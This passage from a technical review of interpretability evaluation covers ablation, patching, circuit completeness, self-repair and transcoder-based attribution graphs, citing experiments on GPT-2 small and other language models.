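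Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a heatmap can get an excellent ROAR score without containing any information about the network. Their example is an image of two pixels, each black or white at random, whose label is the colour of the first. An explanation method gives a score of 2 to the pixel the network is supposed to rely on and 1 to the other. Its heatmaps are then all replaced with a fixed one that ranks the first pixel higher. This heatmap would be the same for any network, yet it gets the best possible ROAR score, because ROAR deletes the pixel that determines the label and the retrained network can only guess.

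The general principle is the data processing inequality. Let $A$ be the heatmap of an image $X$, let $Z$ stand for the network and the explanation method, and let $k$ be any editing step that uses nothing except the heatmap. Then

$$I(Z;\, k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z;\, A \mid X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Editing can lose information about the network but cannot add any. If an edit improves the score anyway, the improvement has some other source.

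Blurring a heatmap is an edit of this kind. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from nine methods and controls, then tested them on three datasets with three fractions of pixels removed. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. The results were much the same for ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently. These counts reflect only the direction of each change, and some changes were small.

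The likely reason is the shape of the holes. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels reached 71 per cent accuracy, but only 28 per cent when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Scattered holes leave enough neighbouring pixels to fill the gaps, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so their poor results with ROAR may be partly due to shape, and methods that combine many noisy maps may succeed partly because their masks are smoother.

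### Making missing inputs familiar

Another option is to keep the original network and give it a better way to handle missing input. Jain, Salman and colleagues named the problem in their 2022 paper *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out parts of a photograph, the black squares themselves influenced the predictions of convolutional networks such as ResNet50, shifting them towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", even if the missing parts had little to do with the object. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so the experimenter can leave some tokens out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that this distorted the predictions much less.

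Hase, Xie and Bansal had studied text classifiers a year earlier, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Training doesn't determine how a classifier should treat a sentence with half its words missing, so its behaviour there depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores therefore depend on the same accidents. They propose adding texts with missing words to the original training data. The experimenter can then test fragments on the same model that the heatmap explains, which is a clear advantage over ROAR. This requires someone able and willing to train the model this way, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

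### Missing information and false information

ROAR has no useful counterpart for circuits. If an experimenter removed every head outside a proposed circuit and retrained the model, the remaining heads could learn the task then, whatever they did before. Circuit researchers have instead focused on what to substitute for the missing activations.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage done by an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the effect of false information introduced by the replacement value. In the flowers prompt, some heads pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, which makes later heads attend less to John. Suppose the experimenter replaces this signal with one from a prompt in which the *second* name is repeated. The later heads now attend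 less to Mary, and the model gives John the higher probability. If the signal had simply been lost, the model would give the two names about equal probability. Spoofing can also occur when the replacement contradicts information elsewhere in the network, so that later components receive a combination of signals that no training text produced.

Researchers who want to know how important a component is are usually interested in deletion. Li and Janson therefore ask how well the model could possibly do without the component, and replace its activation with the constant that does the least harm:

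$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the full model's output on a prompt, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two. Optimal ablation holds $A$ at the constant that minimizes the average gap. This constant is the same for every prompt, so it removes as much information about the particular prompt as zero, an average or a value from an unrelated prompt would. None of those replacements can produce a smaller average gap. Even if the replacement is drawn at random, its expected gap is an average over the values it might take, which can't be lower than the minimum.

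A made-up component $s$ that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often shows how the methods differ. One model outputs $s$, and another outputs $s^2$. The second model's output is always 1, whichever of the two values $s$ takes. The table gives the average squared error after each ablation.

| Replacement | Output is $s$ | Output is $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, which is also the average | 1 | 1 |
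| Value from a random input | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 |

In the first model, resampling doubles the error because it supplies the wrong sign half the time, which is worse than supplying no information. In the second model, replacing an irrelevant component's value with its average, 0, makes the component look important, because it never takes that value when the model runs normally. Using the optimal constant avoids both mistakes.

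In a real network there is no formula for the constant, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the average. They measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation, and 17.7 per cent of that when the replacement came from another random prompt. Li and Janson attribute the rest to spoofing, which would then account for at least two thirds of the loss measured with each of the three usual methods.

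Patching from a matched prompt, with the same sentence but different names, did much better. The optimal loss was 88.9 per cent of the loss from this kind of patching, and the two methods ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907. For zero ablation, the correlation with matched patching was only 0.590. The comparison slightly favours matched patching, which leaves the grammar in place and so deletes less. Matched patching also requires someone to write suitable pairs of prompts, which is easy for sentences about shops and flowers but may be impossible for less regular behaviour.

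The replacement value also affects where researchers locate a fact. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they scramble the subject's name and then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. When they scrambled the name with random noise, restoring the best block of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2 per cent of the lost probability. With an optimal constant, it recovered 42.6 per cent. Restoring blocks in the middle of the network recovered 7.0 per cent on average with noise and 1.7 per cent with the constant. The constant therefore gives a clearer contrast between layers, but that alone doesn't show that it locates the fact more accurately.

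The differences are larger still for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits on the indirect-object task under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 32 per cent lower than under matched patching, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. They also compared their results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had assembled by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29 per cent lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits with even fewer edges had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the hand-built circuit was the product of careful analysis and ought to score well. But a faithfulness score is supposed to determine whether a hand-built circuit is right.

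It is also unclear how much the constants help the circuit. Each one is a vector, so to test a whole circuit the experimenter trains thousands of numbers solely to make the circuit succeed. The constants can supply anything that all the prompts have in common, such as the need for a name at the end, though not whether the answer is Mary or John. The best constant also need not be a value that the component ever produces. It minimises the damage at the output, but the states in between may be as strange as before.

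### Ordinary values in strange combinations

Patching seems safer on this point because every replacement value comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is not enough. Suppose two numbers describe the network's internal state, and the states it reaches on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Take the states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, which both lie on the edge of the disc. Patching the first number of one into the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

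$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

which is well outside. Both numbers are perfectly ordinary, but they never occur together. The only convex shapes that contain all such mixtures are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because a region that contains every mixture of its points must contain every combination of the values that each coordinate can take. For any other convex shape, patching between enough pairs of states will eventually land outside.

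Grant and colleagues then looked for such departures in practice with three techniques: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching along directions that a training procedure selected. They compared the altered activations with natural ones by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three techniques, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone does not invalidate the techniques.

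Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's output doesn't change. If later layers use only the sign of some value, an unusual size doesn't affect them. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. Adding $v$ changes the individual products that are summed to give the layer's output, so it could mislead someone studying single weights.

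Other departures switch on parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that has three hidden units. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. The experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the difference to each B state to try to turn it into an A.

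| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both B states turn into A, but the first changes class only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network distinguishes the classes along this direction. The last row, which follows from their weights, shows a risk of mean ablation, since the network does not classify the average of two A states as A.

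The side effects can also go unnoticed. In an extended version of the network, a third class competes with the other two, and a further signal represents the context. The intervention turns the first B state into A, as intended, as long as this signal is below 0.75. Above that, the network chooses the third class, although without the intervention it would never do so for a signal below 1. Testing only contexts with a weak signal would miss this failure. Grant and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the example shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are in trained models.

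To reduce the risk, they add a term to the training procedure that selects the directions for patching. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each patched state $\hat{h}$, they collect natural states that already have the combination of values the patch is meant to create, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The extra term pulls the patched state towards this target in both distance and direction:

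$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat{h}\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought the patched states closer to natural ones, and the patches changed the output as predicted about as often as before. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the term alone, instead of on the patches' effect on the output, cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The success rate was over 99 per cent either way. Across 30 training runs, directions that produced more natural states also worked better on classes left out of training, and the distance accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in success.

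The method needs natural states with the right combination of values. The language model's dataset had few such states, so Grant and colleagues had to generate extra prompts. If the combination never occurs naturally, the method has no target. The target is also an average of natural states, which can lead to the problem shown in the last row of the table. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

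### Whether strange states change which circuit wins

A disturbance that harmed all circuits equally would lower their scores without changing their ranking. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether faithfulness scores favour the wrong circuit when two candidates are the same size.

They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's. Then they ran it on 100 other prompts, overwriting everything outside it with activations from randomly assigned prompts, and counted how often its answer agreed with the full model's. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they counted valid answers instead. In each pair of circuits, the one with the higher count is better, and the pair is misranked if the KL score favours the other. The circuits came from repeated runs of EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC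 and Edge-SP on four language-model tasks. ACDC removes edges one by one if patching them makes little difference, and Edge-SP learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the KL score misranked for each replacement value used to compute it.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
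| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The resampling column is the most surprising, since researchers regard resampling as relatively mild. Geng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what they call context distortion, in which components inside the circuit receive altered signals from outside, and circuits that happen to work with those signals score higher. But they also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Both measurements expose the circuits to the same kind of altered signals, so context distortion cannot fully explain the disagreement.

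A simpler explanation is that KL divergence and agreement on the answer measure different things. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.7 and John 0.3. One circuit gives them 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Only the first circuit gives the same answer as the model, but its KL divergence is 0.78, while the second circuit's is 0.09. Lower is better, so the second circuit would get the better KL score even if no ablation were involved. Geng and colleagues note that the two measures can give conflicting results near a decision boundary, but argue that the losses are sometimes too large to dismiss.

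Under resampling, the two circuits in a misranked pair usually differed only slightly, by a median of 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on most tasks the median difference amounts to two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more.

The evidence against zero ablation is stronger. Geng and colleagues also tested models whose circuits they knew in advance, swapping some of the correct edges for wrong ones. In one of these models, zero ablation scored the altered circuit above the correct one in 72 per cent of comparisons, although the altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resampling, an altered circuit occasionally scored above the correct one, but never when it matched the model's answers less often by 5 points or more.

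To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from all the tasks and replacement values. The circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point, and the score had misranked them on both sets of prompts. The researchers then restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits, to see whether the score would rank the better circuit higher. For each pair they tried up to 50 selections of connections, ranging from about 80 per cent of the eligible groups down to 5 per cent. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded with 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling. In 60 cases a 5 per cent selection was enough, typically the connections into a single component.

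This result is less decisive than it looks because Geng and colleagues did not test correctly ranked pairs the same way or run matched random controls. Restoring signals might overturn correct rankings just as easily. With 50 attempts per pair, the test may also be easy to pass by chance. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of reversing the order, at least one would do so for 99.5 per cent of pairs. The real figure is unknown, because the attempts were not independent and the check on a second set of prompts makes lucky results less likely. Running the search on correctly ranked pairs with similar gaps between the circuits would measure it.

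The procedure can also help one circuit more than the other. If a connection belongs to the worse circuit but not to the better one, restoring it gives the better circuit the clean signal, while the worse circuit has to compute its own from partly altered inputs. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that a circuit could not have produced alone. Their experiment shows that the ranking of two similar circuits can depend on a few signals from outside, but it does not establish that unnatural signals caused the original mistakes.

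### What each cure gives up

Nearly all of these remedies involve training, and they differ mainly in what they train. ROAR trains a new network, so it doesn't test the one that someone wanted to understand. It is still useful for studying which parts of an image contain information about the label.

Optimal ablation trains only the replacement values, and the method of Grant and colleagues trains only the directions for patching. Both leave the model's weights unchanged, so they still test the original model, but neither ensures that the altered states are natural. Matched prompts require no training and come close to optimal ablation for single components, but they too leave the network in a mixed state.

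The most thorough solution is to train the model from the start to handle input with parts missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. It learned to reconstruct texts in which a mask token had replaced anywhere from none to all of the words, rather than to predict the next token. Masking a word to test a heatmap therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input.

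This makes the input valid, but the result is still ambiguous. A model that has learned to fill gaps can often guess the missing word from its neighbours. If it guesses correctly, masking the word changes the output little, even if the model relies on the word when it is present. Similarly, if a generated image patch restores the snow behind a husky, the output may change little even if the model relies on the snow.

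The loss in performance appears moderate. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison covers the whole design, including a layer of human-readable concepts, so it does not isolate the effect of masking. The larger limitation is that none of this applies to models that other developers have already trained in the usual way.

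Guide Labs also restricts its guarantee to masking input tokens and changing the values of the built-in concepts within the range that training covered. The guarantee does not cover changes to individual attention heads, so patching one could still put Steerling-8B in a state it never reaches on its own. In principle, developers could prepare a model for such changes by overwriting random heads throughout training. This would tend to encourage spare heads that take over when others fail. The resulting model would be safer to test by ablation, but it would differ from the one ordinary training produces, and its circuits would probably be harder to find.

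## What an explanation leaves out

Ordinary training produces spare attention heads, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and a circuit can score well without including them. Most faithfulness scores check whether the named parts are enough, so they are poor at detecting parts that nobody named. Heatmap and circuit researchers each have a property they call completeness, and both properties sound as if they would fix this problem.

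### Completeness as a sum

For a heatmap $\phi$, completeness is the sum-to-output axiom that integrated gradients satisfies, with $x'$ as the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this useful when people care about the number itself, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums.

The completeness axiom fixes the sum of a heatmap's scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley values give each input half. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, but so would −99 and 100. They say that choosing between integrated gradients and Shapley values here is somewhat subjective.

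The integrated gradients heatmap could easily mislead a reader because it gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though setting $x_2$ to its baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as setting $x_1$ to its baseline does. Adding axioms narrows the choice of method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every proof singling out integrated gradients assumes the class of methods and the path in advance.

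### Completeness as an experiment

For circuits, Wang and colleagues made completeness something to test. Let $F(C)$ and $F(M)$ be the average logit differences of the circuit and the full model. They remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and compare what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness score} = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

A complete circuit has a low score for every subset $K$ of its components. When $K$ is empty, the score is the gap of 0.46 that corresponds to the published 87 per cent. Other choices of $K$ test whether removing the same components affects the circuit and the model in the same way. If removing the name-copying heads ruins the circuit's performance but not the model's, the model must have something that the circuit lacks.

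A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tried only a few. Removing random subsets or a whole class of heads gave low incompleteness scores. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximise the score, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. (The published faithfulness score is also 87 per cent, by coincidence.) These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The naive circuit, which lacks the backup heads, failed even on random subsets and whole classes, so adding heads did improve the explanation. But the two circuits were about equally incomplete on the subsets chosen to maximise the score.

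Wang and colleagues also tested minimality, which means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there has to be some $K$ that gives a high value of

$$\text{minimality score} = \big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

The set $K$ is necessary because a backup head matters only once the heads it backs up are removed. Every head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold when the experimenter can choose $K$ to suit each head.

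Minimality is much easier to establish than completeness. To show minimality, the experimenter only has to present one suitable subset $K$ for each head. Completeness has to hold for every $K$, so one bad subset refutes it, and testing a sample of subsets can't prove it even if they all pass.

### When either of two parts is enough

To motivate their test, Wang and colleagues imagine a model that contains two separate copies of a sub-circuit, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if at least one of them works (an OR gate). Suppose the logit difference is 4 when the model succeeds and 0 when neither copy works.

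| Test | Proposed circuit: $C_1$ | Proposed circuit: $C_1$ and $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate the circuit | 4 | 0 |
| Remove $C_1$ from the circuit and the model | Circuit 0, model 4 | Circuit 4, model 4 |

The circuit that omits half the mechanism gets a perfect score for sufficiency. Ablating it leaves the output at 4, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete, but the output would also stay at 4 if $C_1$ had nothing to do with the task. Patching one copy at a time is even less useful, because the output never changes and neither copy seems to matter.

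Search methods tend to leave out some inputs to OR gates. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish OR gates, which need only one of their inputs, from AND gates, which need all of them, and adders, which sum them. They show that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness score keeps every input to AND gates and adders, but only one input to each OR gate. Repeated searches can keep different OR inputs and so return different circuits.

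Most searches use noising, which misses OR gates. Denoising finds them because restoring any one input restores the output, but it misses the inputs to AND gates, such as "Nobel" and "Peace". Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search. They assign edges that only noising finds to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds to OR gates, and edges that both find to adders. The two searches must be equally strict, or some adder edges will be mislabeled. Real components may fall between the types. For example, a backup that restores half of a lost signal is partly redundant and partly additive.

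Chen and colleagues ablate the whole circuit and measure the damage, much like Arora, Wu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose this over Wang and colleagues' completeness score because a sample of subsets may be too small to be reliable. This avoids that problem but brings back the ambiguity in the second row of the table.

Two redundant pixels cause the same trouble for a heatmap. Take the function

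$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

with both pixels at 1 and a baseline of 0. Either pixel alone keeps the output at 1. The gradient is zero for both pixels, and so is the occlusion score, so these methods report that neither pixel matters. A heatmap with scores of 1 and 0 adds up correctly, and its top pixel is sufficient alone, though the heatmap leaves out half the evidence. If the test removes one pixel at a time, the heatmap with the best infidelity is the one that gives both pixels zero.

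Splitting the credit equally looks fairer, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values do so here. But Shapley values split it equally for quite different functions as well:

| How the output depends on the pixels | Output with both | With one deleted | With both deleted | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ |
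| Output is their average | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½, ½ |

A heatmap has only one number per pixel, so it cannot show these differences. A circuit explanation can show them if the researchers have found both parts and worked out how they combine.

### Models that repair themselves

GPT-2 small contains something close to an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated their search on the ablated model and picked out the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect. Four closely resembled the usual copying heads. The rest were more varied, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that the model learns to work without them.

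Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers compensate for ablated attention layers even in language models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this kind of self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial, and its size varied a lot between prompts. Chen and colleagues report that the OR gates they find in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function.

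Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues show this with a component that outputs $x$, normally equal to some input $u$, and a later component that adds $f$, so the final output is $y = x + f$. Ablation sets $x$ to zero. One possibility, which they call erasure, is that $f$ always equals $-x$. Under self-repair, $f$ is zero as long as $x = u$ and switches to $u$ otherwise. With $u = 3$:

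| | Ordinary run | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Ablating a component leaves the output unchanged in both self-repair and erasure. In self-repair, the component had supplied the whole answer, and a later component makes up for its loss. In erasure, the later component was already removing the signal before it reached the output. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart only by examining what the later component does.

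It is debatable whether a backup head that stays idle on ordinary prompts belongs in an explanation of how the model handles them. Wang and colleagues' completeness test counts it, because the test compares the circuit with the model after both have been damaged. But the model doesn't reach that damaged state on its own, so a description of the undamaged model could reasonably leave the backup out. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about the backup, since removing only the active heads would achieve little.

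### Prompts that the circuit does not cover

Even a circuit with no missing components may explain less than its name suggests, because researchers find it on one set of prompts and name it after a whole task. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to look for prompts that would make the model answer wrongly. The circuit detects the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeats the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred John to Mary on 23.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John. This is some evidence for the explanation, though Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found such prompts without it. The heads that normally steer attention away from John also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour that the description of the circuit does not cover.

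Rai, Geva and Yao tested coverage more systematically in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They first showed that one circuit can combine two mechanisms without scoring lower. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they searched for circuits for addition and for entity binding (recalling, for example, which object is in which box). Each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's edges.

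| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 28 per cent of the edges belonged to both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit, so it was mostly a union of the two. A researcher could not tell from its scores that the model handles the two halves of the data differently.

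The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the subject matter or the number of people or objects. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. Circuits for simple sequence completion transferred every time.

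Some of these failures may be slight, because the criterion counts any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure. Others are severe. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer in only one direction doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, since the mechanism for a harder variant may include the one for an easier variant. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before the search and finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, not proof of them.

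A circuit can also fail on particular prompts of the same kind that researchers used to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) look for the prompts on which a published circuit differs most from the full model. One of their worst cases for the Python documentation circuit is a function whose arguments include "header", "response" and "node". The text has already described the first two, and the full model correctly continues with "node". The circuit ranks "file" first and "line" second, which are both arguments of a different function in the prompt that supplied the replacement values. In another case, the model chooses "names" and the circuit chooses "image", which again comes from the other function.

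The connections outside this circuit carry argument names that can change the answer, but the circuit's description leaves these connections out. Spoofing partly explains the failures, because the replacement values supply misleading names. The circuit for naming a later year held up better in one of its worst cases, a prompt about a dispute that began in 1694, where the circuit and the model both ranked "95" first.

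A heatmap describes only the input it was computed for, so it cannot fail in this way. But people who conclude from a few heatmaps that a classifier "uses the snow" are making a similar generalisation, usually without testing it.

### Graphs of a substitute model

Some circuit explanations describe a substitute for the model. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wanted circuits made of readable features instead of whole heads and layers, so they trained transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers preferred the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

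Researchers build a replacement model by replacing every MLP layer with transcoder features. The best one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. To get closer, they build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and keeps the attention patterns from the original run. The local model's output matches the original's exactly by construction, so this agreement is no evidence that the mechanisms match.

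An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model contribute to one output. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the error nodes, which stand for the corrections at each layer. Error nodes send signals to later nodes but have no inputs, so the graph cannot show where their signals come from.

To measure how much the errors matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute sizes of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

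$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score, which differs from other measures of the same name, is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

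Suppose an output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets half of its own input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, which gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = 0.67$$

The completeness score is higher because it counts each explained step, even when the rest of the path leads back to an error.

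On one example prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer. Researchers then remove the less influential nodes to make a graph readable, and count the removed nodes as errors. On another prompt, the default setting cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55, which lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. In *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn that a graph dominated by error nodes may miss important mechanisms. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why a model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, because almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node.

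Neither score measures what the graph omits by keeping attention fixed. If a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", a graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A graph for the flowers prompt would have the same gap. Much of Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of heads that change where other heads attend, and an attribution graph takes the resulting attention pattern as given. A graph could score perfectly on both tests and still leave out how the model selected "Mary".

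Since the graph describes a substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

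### Mechanisms that only the substitute has

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different method from the layer's own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these same two features for each input. Olah then changed the training data so that 5 per cent of it was copies of a single point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detects this point and produces the whole output for it. The features for the three individual inputs shifted so that they stayed off at this point. The transcoder had memorised the point, although the network it was meant to explain treats it like any other.

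The cause is the penalty that keeps few features active, because handling the point properly takes three features and memorising it takes only one. The output is right either way, but small changes to the input reveal the difference. Changing the first input affects only the first output in the real network, but it affects all three in the transcoder because they depend on the same feature. Olah therefore added a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the network's. This removed the memorised feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. He presents the work as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match of derivatives to be desirable in real models, which pack many features into the same neurons.

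Cross-layer transcoders have more room to depart from the original, because they can skip entire steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a two-layer network built by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

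so either $e$ or $f$ is 1 if the first pair differs, and either $g$ or $h$ is 1 if the second pair differs. The second layer combines them in a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

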